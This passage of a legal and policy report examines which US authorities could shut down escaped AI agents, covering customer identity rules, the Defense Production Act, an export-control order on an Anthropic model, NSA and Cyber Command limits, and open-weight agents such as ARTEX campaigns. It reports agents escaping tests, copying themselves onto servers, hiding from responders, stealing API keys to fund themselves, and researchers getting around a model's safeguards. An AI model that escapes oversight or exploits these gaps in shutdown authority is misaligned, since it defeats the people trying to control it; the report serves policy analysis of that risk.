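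Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training large AI models that could help with hacking. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers from giving the government such customers' details without legal process. CDT also pointed out in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to ask Americans for documents too, to find out which customers were foreign.

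Commerce appears to have neither finished nor withdrawn the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal in a version based on a March 2025 copy. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI training reports, but the identity checks are based on an order he signed in January 2021.

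In November 2026, Commerce adopted a narrower customer check through export controls. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The copies in Palisade's replication tests each needed only one or two processors, so the rule would be very unlikely to catch a small runaway system.

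Identity checks would make it harder for an agent to open dozens of accounts, and they would give investigators someone to contact. They would not stop an agent from using stolen accounts or submitting stolen documents. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that such mandates could drive companies away from legitimate security work, and that the government should first try tougher penalties, better enforcement and better security. Identity checks would reduce privacy, but tougher penalties can deter only people who choose to break the law, not an agent that nobody is directing.

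### Could the government order a shutdown?

Suppose an American company's agent has copied itself to a US data centre whose owner declines to shut the copy down. A judge can issue a seizure warrant if there is evidence of a crime, but an accidental escape may not involve a crime. The government would then have to seek authority in economic and communications law.

| Power | What it requires | Could it shut down the machines? |
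|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need, normally involving short supply | Arguable, but apparently untested |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A national emergency over a threat with a substantial foreign source, and a foreign interest in the property | Probably not |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | War or a threat of war, for wired networks | At most, it might cut their connections |
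| Export controls | Controlled items or technology going abroad or to a foreign national | Not directly |

The Defense Production Act is the most promising of these. The president can use it to make companies put government orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Commerce's regulations under the act allow allocation directives that require a company to stop producing something or prohibit it from using certain items. Officials could try to use such a directive to bar a provider from running particular machines.

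But the regulations allow allocations only when supplies are too short for priority orders to work. A provider could reasonably argue that the government does not need its servers and only wants them turned off. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, so officials would first have to check that these powers were in force.

The act might help even when a provider is willing to cooperate, because it protects companies from liability for damages caused by complying with an order. A provider nervous about disconnecting a customer might therefore prefer to receive an order, if the government could find a valid basis for one.

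The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president wide powers to block transactions in an emergency, but the threat must originate "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". An American developer's test agent running on American servers does not meet that requirement. The government would have a better argument if a foreign group had released the agent or if it was attacking from foreign servers. Even then, the president could block only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and an attack from abroad does not by itself create such an interest in a US data centre.

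IEEPA also exempts "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that a model and its outputs might qualify.

Section 706 of the Communications Act, at 47 U.S.C. 606, lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. That term covers equipment and services incidental to sending signals by cable, so it might include a data centre's internet connections, but probably not its processors. Cutting all of a centre's connections would also disconnect every other customer there. The president can close radio stations in a wider range of emergencies, but this would do little against an agent in a wired data centre.

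### The June 2026 export-control order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter restricting both versions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it removed access for everyone.

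The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that this had made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model tested could produce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though others could check the comparison.

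Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but never one this broad. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, even though the restriction applied to foreign nationals generally. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

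Using a model over the internet is probably not an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay argues that access would not become an export even if users could extract some of the technology by training a rival model on the answers. It compares this to finished software, where someone can sometimes reconstruct source code from a program, but the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

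In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein finds the government's legal framework plausible on its face because some of the model's answers might be controlled technology. But he doubts that remote use is an export, and notes that the House had passed a bill in January to bring some remote access under export law. The bill would have been less necessary if the law already covered such access. Four House members from both parties later asked Commerce whether it had followed the law's notice and interagency procedures (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

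A company sued over the order on June 23, but the dispute ended without any apparent court ruling on the main question. On June 26, Commerce let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and faster warnings about misuse.

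The episode shows that Washington can get a cooperative American developer to withdraw a model quickly. Such an order would be less useful against an agent that had escaped from a test, because the agent would not depend on customers' access. The order did not require Anthropic to turn the model off, and its American employees could lawfully have kept running it. Rozenshtein warns that a control on the weights could lock out foreign researchers whom a company needs to fix the problem. In a breakout, those researchers might include some of the engineers trying to stop the agents.

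Export controls fit the model weights themselves much better. If Commerce had restricted the weights, an agent that copied them to a foreign server would be moving controlled technology abroad. But a licence requirement cannot physically stop the transfer, and the developer would already want to prevent it.

The order may still have made companies more likely to comply with informal requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company that had seen Anthropic lose access to its newest model for 18 days had good reason to take such a request seriously.

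### Is voluntary cooperation enough?

Providers usually want a runaway agent removed as much as the government does. It may be using stolen computing power or payment cards, and its attacks can lead other networks to block the provider's IP addresses. No public account of the 2026 breakouts describes a company refusing to remove an agent it knew was loose. In most cases, a provider with good evidence and an FBI contact would probably act before any agency could draft an order.

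Cooperation is less certain when a company and the government disagree about the facts. Before the June order, the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic thought the evidence was weak and said the government had described it only verbally. A cloud provider could face a similar request about one of its customers, based on intelligence the government will not share.

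The provider may also have innocent customers on the same machines. If an agent has broken into a server that handles a hospital's prescriptions, disconnecting the server could hurt patients. The hospital may ask for time to move its work, while the agent's other victims may want the server shut off immediately. Neither the provider's contract nor federal law determines whose interests should come first.

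Liability also makes providers reluctant to shut customers down. Standard contracts let providers suspend service and limit what a customer can claim, but large customers often negotiate their own terms. A customer that is wrongly shut down can sue under its contract, while the people harmed when a provider waits too long may have no relationship with it and never find out which data centre the attack came from.

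Some providers also develop AI or invest in companies that do. Google trains its Gemini models and runs its own cloud, so if one of its agents escaped onto its own servers, there might be no independent company able to shut it down. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers still found a flaw in June that led to trouble for Anthropic, so such ties do not always keep a company quiet. But the government should not have to rely on a company to report problems that could cost that company money.

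The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a model after a loss of control or certain other incidents. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* still showed the bill in committee in late August.

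The bill mainly covers companies that operate expensive models, sell access to them and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would not cover a provider that only rented out the server running an escaped copy. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this exempts the Hugging Face breach. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

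Congress could close both gaps by covering any test that affects outsiders' computers and by allowing short-term emergency orders to whoever is hosting a copy. Those orders should come with protection from liability and quick review by a judge. The main objection is that officials could abuse the power. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the June order arrived. The risk of abuse is a good reason to require published standards and evidence that a judge can examine, but a weaker reason to have no shutdown law, since officials acted in June without one, under a law that may not have allowed it.

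## Legal limits on NSA and Cyber Command inside the United States

NSA and Cyber Command employ some of the government's most skilled hackers, but neither can normally enter a private computer in the United States to remove an AI agent. They have much more freedom on military networks, and Cyber Command can disable software on a foreign server if the president or the Secretary of Defense approves. Inside the United States, they would mainly help the FBI and CISA.

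General Joshua Rudd runs both NSA and Cyber Command, but their powers are separate. NSA is an intelligence agency. It might discover where an AI agent is running and how it works, but it has no general power to shut the agent down. Cyber Command is a military command that can attack computers when ordered to. Holding both jobs does not allow Rudd to use an intelligence power to justify a military operation.

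### NSA's foreign intelligence mission

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, directs NSA to collect signals intelligence (communications and other electronic signals) for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The order defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and people, or international terrorists. An AI agent that has escaped from a company in California is none of these, though NSA might still learn about it while watching a foreign government that was trying to steal a copy.

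Inside the United States, NSA must also follow the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government generally must show a special court probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

Section 702 of FISA let NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The FISA court approved general procedures once a year, and NSA could then require American phone, internet and cloud companies to hand over a target's communications. The section expired on June 12, 2026, but the court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. *The restoration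 of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of November 18, Congress had not settled whether to restore the section through the annual defence bill.

Section 702 could help investigators follow a foreign hacker who was running a malicious agent from an American cloud account. It would help little with an agent that escaped from an American company, because there may be no foreigner to target and the section does not allow NSA to target the company.

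### Why an American AI is not a "foreign power"

FISA's definition of a foreign power covers foreign governments and the organisations they control, factions of foreign nations, foreign political organisations, international terrorist groups, and groups that spread weapons of mass destruction. An AI agent that an American company built and lost control of fits none of these categories.

The runaway system is also unlikely to be an *agent* of a foreign power. FISA defines an agent as a person who does certain things, such as spying or sabotage, usually on a foreign power's behalf. Its definition of a person includes an "entity", so a government lawyer could argue that software counts as a person. But the lawyer would still have to connect the software to a foreign power, and a system that escaped from an American test is not working for one.

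Executive Order 12333 also requires the attorney general to find probable cause that a target is a foreign power or an agent of one before an intelligence agency uses a technique in the United States that would require a warrant in a criminal case. Secretly searching a private server would normally require a warrant.

If a foreign government steals the AI and runs it, that government is the foreign power, and NSA can investigate its operation. Early in an incident, however, nobody may know whether a foreign government is involved, and suspicion alone does not establish probable cause.

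### Military networks and help for civilian agencies

NSA's other mission is to protect national security systems, mainly the classified, military and intelligence networks that CISA's directives do not cover. Rudd is the government's "national manager" for the security of these systems. NSA also helps the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military, but mostly by advising them.

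NSA can help with an incident outside these systems if a civilian agency asks. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies give any federal department specialised equipment, technical knowledge or the help of expert staff. The lending agency's general counsel must approve each use of expert staff. NSA could therefore help the FBI analyse a captured copy of an agent or help CISA write an alert about it. Borrowing NSA's staff would not give the FBI any new power to enter a computer.

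### NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center

NSA's main contact point for AI companies is its Super Intelligence Security Center (formerly the AI Security Center), part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with industry. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines its subject as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The page mostly describes protecting AI systems from foreign adversaries, though that definition would also cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server.

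Besides its work on data centre security and joint exercises under NSPM-11, the centre may help companies vet staff and do security research they could not do alone, according to Horizon. It also works with CAISSI at NIST on model evaluations. One of its concerns is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's answers. In September 2026, NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were doing this on an industrial scale.

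The centre also helped write the October guidance on control incidents, according to NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). NSA needs no surveillance powers to receive a developer's voluntary report under that guidance, because the company is sharing its own information. If the centre had already tested the model, its staff might quickly recognise how the agent was hiding or moving between machines. But the centre's published duties do not include ordering a company to stop an agent or removing one from a third party's server.

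NSA might also be a customer of the company it was advising. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reporting from June that Anthropic was helping NSA use its Mythos model for offensive hacking. Such work would give NSA useful experience with the model, but also a reason to want it kept in service.

### Cyber Command's power to act abroad

The main statute on military hacking, 10 U.S.C. 394, directs the Secretary of Defense to prepare for cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized to do so". According to the text published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, these operations are meant to defend the United States and its allies, "including in response to malicious cyber activity" by a foreign power. The statute uses FISA's definition of a foreign power, according to FindLaw's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*.

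An American company's escaped agent therefore isn't the one kind of attacker the section names. But the word "including" leaves room for others, so the section doesn't prevent Cyber Command from acting against an AI with no foreign government behind it. Authorisation is the harder requirement, and it has to come from outside the section.

Section 1642 of the defence act Congress passed in 2018 lets the president or the Secretary of Defense have Cyber Command take proportionate action in foreign cyberspace. It applies when Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the US government or people. In 2022 Congress added a similar power for attacks by any foreign power on the government or critical infrastructure. Neither provision allows operations on American computers or covers an AI that is acting for nobody.

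For other operations abroad, Cyber Command relies on the president's authority as commander in chief. A 2011 law affirms that the military may conduct offensive cyber operations "upon direction by the President", as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. In 2018 Trump signed a classified directive, NSPM-13, that reportedly lets the president delegate approval of some operations to the Secretary of Defense. Delegation should save time, but other agencies still check whether an operation would interfere with their work, and the current rules are secret.

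Congress may not hear about an operation of this kind. Another statute requires the Secretary to notify Congress of sensitive cyber operations that carry certain risks, such as collateral damage or political retaliation, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §395*. But this requirement mainly covers operations against countries and foreign terrorist organisations. If Cyber Command deleted an ownerless AI from a private company's server abroad, the Secretary might not have to report it.

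### The Posse Comitatus Act

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Under 10 U.S.C. 275, the Secretary of Defense must issue rules that bar service members from directly participating in a search, seizure, arrest or similar activity when the military supports law enforcement, unless another law allows it.

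Courts have used three tests to decide whether troops are executing the laws: whether the troops took a direct, active part in law enforcement, whether military involvement pervaded the work of civilian officers, and whether the troops subjected civilians to military power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory". Judges developed these tests in cases about soldiers, roadblocks and armed standoffs, and no court appears to have applied them to deleting software from a private server.

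If the server's owner asked for help, Cyber Command could probably remove the agent without violating the act, because it would not be compelling anyone. It would still need the Defense Department to accept a request first.

If the FBI had a warrant, a service member who entered the server and deleted the AI agent would be taking a direct part in a search and seizure, which the rules under section 275 forbid. Federal law allows the military to give expert advice to police, so the service member could advise the FBI on how to write the removal command, but an FBI agent would have to send it. This requirement keeps a civilian who answers to a judge responsible for what happens on the owner's machine.

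The hardest case is one in which the military has neither consent nor a warrant. Entering a company's server against its will and deleting files is a compulsory use of military power, and the compulsion test does not depend on whether there has been a crime. The government could argue, with some force, that deleting an accidentally escaped agent does not execute any law, because nobody has broken one. It could compare the deletion to emergency work such as fighting wildfires and piling up sandbags, which troops do without violating the act.

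Even if a court accepted the government's argument, that would only remove the Posse Comitatus Act's prohibition. Cyber Command would still need another legal basis for entering the server, and it would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which also applies to soldiers.

### Support on request and emergency exceptions

A civilian agency can ask the Defense Department for help in an emergency. Under the department's rules, officials consider the request's legality, cost and risk, whether it might require lethal force, whether the task is appropriate for the military, and how it would affect readiness. The Secretary of Defense would probably have to approve the use of Cyber Command's teams, which could then help find the AI agent, work out how it spreads and advise on removing it.

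Immediate response authority is faster because it lets a local commander act on a civil authority's request when there is no time to get approval from above. The commander can use available people and equipment to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. An AI agent's attack on a hospital could justify this if a local government asked for help. But the rule explicitly excludes compulsory military power over civilians, so it would not allow a commander to enter a company's server without permission.

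The Insurrection Act is the best-known exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. It lets the president use troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or when rebellion, unlawful groups or certain kinds of violence stop the government from enforcing the law. The act was clearly written for people, because the president must order the insurgents to disperse and go home peacefully before sending troops. That requirement is hard to apply to software. If an AI-caused blackout led to widespread rioting, the president might use the act against the rioters, but that would not establish a power to enter a data centre.

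A president might instead claim constitutional power to repel a sudden attack or to protect federal property. The claim would be strongest if the agent was disabling military communications from a server that nobody else could reach in time. But in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize private steel mills without authority from Congress, even though he said a strike would endanger the war in Korea. If the military took over a company's server, the company would probably cite that case.

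### The National Guard

The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to the National Guard unless the president has called it into federal service, so it does not restrict Guard units under a governor's command. Several states have Guard cyber units, and governors have used them to help after attacks. Minnesota's governor, for example, activated the Guard in July 2025 after a cyberattack disabled much of St. Paul's computer network.

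The city of St. Paul wanted the Guard's help. Without the owner's consent, a Guard unit needs authority under state law to enter a private server, and it still has to obey the Fourth Amendment. Its command also ends roughly at the state border, and an AI agent can move to another state in minutes. The Guard is probably most useful for helping local governments and hospitals clean their own machines.

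### One AI on three servers

Suppose copies of the same escaped AI are running on a private server in Virginia, on a military network and on a company's server in Finland.

| Location | Who can disable the copy | Whose approval they need |
|---|---|---|
| Private server in Virginia | The owner or cloud provider | Nobody's |
| | The FBI | The owner's or a judge's, except perhaps when lives are in danger |
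| | Cyber Command, as support to a civilian agency | The Secretary of Defense's, plus the owner's consent |
| Military network | Cyber Command and the units that run the network | Their military commanders' |
| Server in Finland | The owner or the Finnish authorities | Whatever Finnish law requires |
| | Cyber Command | The president's, or the Secretary of Defense's if the president has delegated the decision |

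Commanders can disconnect the infected machine from the military network without going to court. Users agree to monitoring when they log in, which makes it easier to search for other copies. Cyber Command can block traffic from the Virginia server at the edge of the military network, but it cannot enter that server just because the attack came from there. A defence contractor's own office network is also private property.

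The AI could also have started on a military network. Just Security reports that in May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies to make their models available on classified systems. If an agent running on one of those models escaped, the military would have the same responsibility to shut it down as any other operator. The military would still need permission to remove copies from private computers.

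NSA may be able to investigate the copy on the server in Finland and pass what it learns to the FBI. The software is identical to the Virginia copy, but a foreign company's activities can count as foreign intelligence. If an American company rents the Finnish server, the stricter rules on surveillance of Americans may apply again.

Finland is an ally, so the sensible approach would be to ask its government to have the server shut down. A secret operation could damage relations and might violate Finnish sovereignty. If the US government intended to hide its role, lawyers would have to consider whether the operation was a covert action, which requires a presidential finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that covert action aims to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, and excludes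 traditional military activities. Deleting one escaped program probably does not meet that definition.

Cyber Command has reportedly disrupted malicious software spread across many private computers before. The Washington Post reported in October 2020 that it had attacked TrickBot, a criminal botnet of at least a million machines. Around that time, infected machines received a file that cut them off from the servers controlling them, although the criminals soon began to recover. The operation was aimed at servers abroad, but the file probably reached computers in the United States too. No court is known to have ruled on whether affecting American machines in this way was lawful.

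### The August 2026 memorandum on private hackers

In August 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that lets the government authorise American companies to hack foreign cybercriminals. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a programme under two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. Companies that pass vetting can propose operations to spy on criminals' computers or disrupt them. The directors must review each operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

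The companies act under government control, which is meant to keep them within the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement. The programme therefore does not let a victim hack back on its own. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* said the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". The directors had until October to write the operating procedures, and part of the memorandum is classified.

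The programme's targets are "cyber-enabled transnational criminal organizations". The memorandum defines one as "any foreign group that conducts cyber-enabled crime" against the government, Americans or American interests. The group must not be part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. If a gang in another country released an AI agent to steal money, the gang would qualify, and a company could get approval to attack the agent's servers.

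An AI with no people behind it almost certainly does not meet the definition. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were a group in a loose sense, but "criminal organization" normally means people. The agents were also not foreign, and it is doubtful that they committed a crime. The definition requires officials to assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, but it does not require them to assume that a group exists. Officials who found malicious software abroad without knowing who had released it would have to decide whether the evidence pointed to a gang or an accident.

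The programme would also be of little use once the agent reached an American server. Its procedures must require a company that unintentionally targets a computer in the United States to stop, limit the information it keeps, and immediately notify the programme, which then tells the Justice Department.

The memorandum could even lead to a runaway system. Just Security points out that it doesn't prevent companies from using AI agents for these operations, possibly with little human supervision. Just Security recommends realistic testing beforehand, tamper-proof logs and a built-in way to shut each agent down. These precautions are worthwhile because an agent built to attack real computers could do more harm than one that escaped from a test.

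### Should the military have more power at home?

In March 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, General Paul Nakasone, who then led both NSA and Cyber Command, described to senators the strongest reason for wider powers. He said foreign hackers knew that NSA could not watch American networks, so they rented servers in the United States and finished their work before anyone could get a warrant. The same gap could protect an AI agent, even by accident. The agent might start in Finland, where NSA could see it, and then copy itself to Virginia, where NSA would have to stop following it.

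NSA and Cyber Command also employ some of the best of the few people who know how to find an AI agent that is trying to hide. Civilian agencies badly need these people, and CISA is short of staff. Making them wait for a formal request could be harmful when new copies are appearing every hour.

An argument against letting NSA search private servers for dangerous software starts with what the agency did before FISA. From 1945 to 1975, NSA and its predecessors obtained copies of international telegrams from American companies, and for some of that time NSA kept watch lists that included civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. Congress passed FISA partly in response. Searching private servers would give NSA access to much more than telegrams, because the servers also hold people's messages, medical records and business files.

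Critics say the current limits already fail. In November 2026, more than two dozen groups, including the ACLU, wrote to congressional leaders about section 702. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes their claim that officials had misused the provision to spy on protesters, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes a secret court ruling that reportedly criticised agencies for searching Americans' messages with tools that did not log the searches. FBI Director Kash Patel says that over 99% of the bureau's searches now follow the rules, but that figure would leave out any unlogged searches.

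This record concerns surveillance, and deleting one identified program is a narrower power. But officials would have to find the program first, probably by searching many innocent people's machines. Military and intelligence operations are also usually secret, so an owner whose server stopped working might never learn whom to sue.

The civil liberties case is stronger, mainly because the military can help without new powers. If Congress let judges issue warrants after accidental break-ins, the FBI could enter the Virginia server with NSA and Cyber Command experts advising it. The Defense Department could prepare now by agreeing with the FBI and CISA on a standard request for help with a runaway AI, and by choosing which staff it would send.

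## Rogue agents built on open-weight models

An agent built on an open-weight model has no central off switch. Responders can still target the person who launched it, the machines it runs on, the money it spends and the vulnerabilities it exploits, but different companies and agencies would handle each of these. No public account describes such an agent operating on the internet without human control. The closest real cases are the AI hacking tools that criminals and state-backed groups used widely in late 2026, but people directed those tools.

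### What disappears without a developer

Alibaba, which develops the open-weight Qwen models, could not have stopped the Qwen agent in Palisade's demonstration the way OpenAI stopped its own agents in July. The agent's copies did not depend on Alibaba, and the company would not have known they existed.

The developer also has no record of what such an agent does. METR could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept transcripts. If an agent runs its model on a hacked server, the only logs may be on that server and the victims' machines.

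No company has a clear duty to report the agent. The state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, which usually excludes someone who downloads a model and gives it tools. Victims can report an intrusion to the FBI or CISA, but they will know only what happened on their own networks.

No one can recall a flawed open-weight model. The company that published it can release a safer one, but the old copies still work and nobody has to replace them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, control access or withdraw a model once its weights are public. By contrast, when Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 in June, customers could not keep using the old version.

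### How far open-weight models lag

The same study found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. A harder test required a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier, so it lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test.

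AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also have no active defenders, so a model's success there does not show that it could get through a well-protected company's network.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run than Opus 4.5. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which may partly make up for DeepSeek's lower ability.

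The lag could widen again because two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026. AISI does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

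### ARTEX and the federal warnings

An agentic offensive framework is software that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. ARTEX, the best-known one, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing.

On November 13, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that criminals and other hackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions.

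The FBI originally wrote that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT company, had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems. The version in Great Bend Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says only that the attackers tried to sign in. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the security company Huntress found that at least 162 were compromised.

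ARTEX has no model of its own. Users can connect it to closed models such as Claude and GPT or to open-weight ones. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' systems, particularly DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and other closed models. Hackers' preferences may have changed since, but the FBI's finding covers only ARTEX.

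CISA followed on November 30 with a broader alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which reports "numerous incidents" at civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson would not tell The Record how many federal agencies attackers had breached (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The next day, FBI Director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, a six-step programme meant to help organisations prepare for intrusions and report them faster (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

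None of the attacks in these warnings is known to have involved a runaway system. People chose the tasks, though the agents did much of the work. In one case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a hacker had directed a DeepSeek agent through the messaging app Telegram and carried out some of the attack by hand. These attacks would not count as control incidents under the October guidance, because the agents were following instructions.

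### If the operator loses control or walks away

One ARTEX campaign nearly funded itself. From October 3 to November 5, agents stole API keys, which are codes that give paying customers access to AI models. They tested the keys and pooled them to pay for more model use, which let them look for more keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* relays Amazon's account of the campaign, including the operators' instructions to work through a fixed list of countries.

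If those operators had abandoned them, the agents might have kept running for a while, since they were already finding ways to pay for the model. But they still relied on companies that sell access to models, and those companies could have cancelled the stolen keys. Turning off the servers running ARTEX would also have stopped them.

An agent that copied both its software and its model to hacked machines would have neither weakness. Palisade showed that this is possible on easy targets, and Mondaq lists a report of researchers building a self-replicating AI worm that runs entirely on local open-weight models.

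Arresting the operator would then no longer stop the attack, though the operator might still know where the first copies went or how to shut them down.

The operator's original intent would still matter, because the FBI needs a suspected crime to get a warrant. But the copies investigators find may be identical whether a criminal released the agent or a student lost control of it during a lawful experiment.

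### Who controls what is left

| What responders can target | Who controls it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The person who launched the agent | The FBI and Justice Department, or foreign police, can investigate and arrest | The person may be unknown or unable to stop it |
| Machines running the model | Cloud providers and other owners | They may be abroad or not know what is running |
| Online services that run open-weight models | Companies such as DeepSeek and Hugging Face | An agent with its own copy of the weights doesn't need them |
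| Accounts and payments | Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, with Treasury in charge of sanctions | The agent may use stolen accounts |
| Sites that distribute weights | Companies such as Hugging Face | Removing a file does not affect existing copies |
| Possible victims' computers | Their owners, with advice from CISA | There are too many to secure quickly |

Police can sometimes find the operator. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and that most of the attacks involved ARTEX. The FBI made investigating and disrupting hackers the first pillar of the cyber strategy it published in September, so pursuing an operator would be ordinary work for it.

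If the operator is out of reach, a cloud provider can turn off a rented server without a warrant, and the FBI can get a warrant to delete copies of the agent from hacked machines.

Software that uses an open-weight model may still reach it through a company's online service, where the company can block it. Ukraine's cyber response team reported in July 2025 that malware called LameHug was getting its commands from a Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. Hugging Face could have blocked LameHug's requests, though it could not have taken Qwen away from everyone who had downloaded it.

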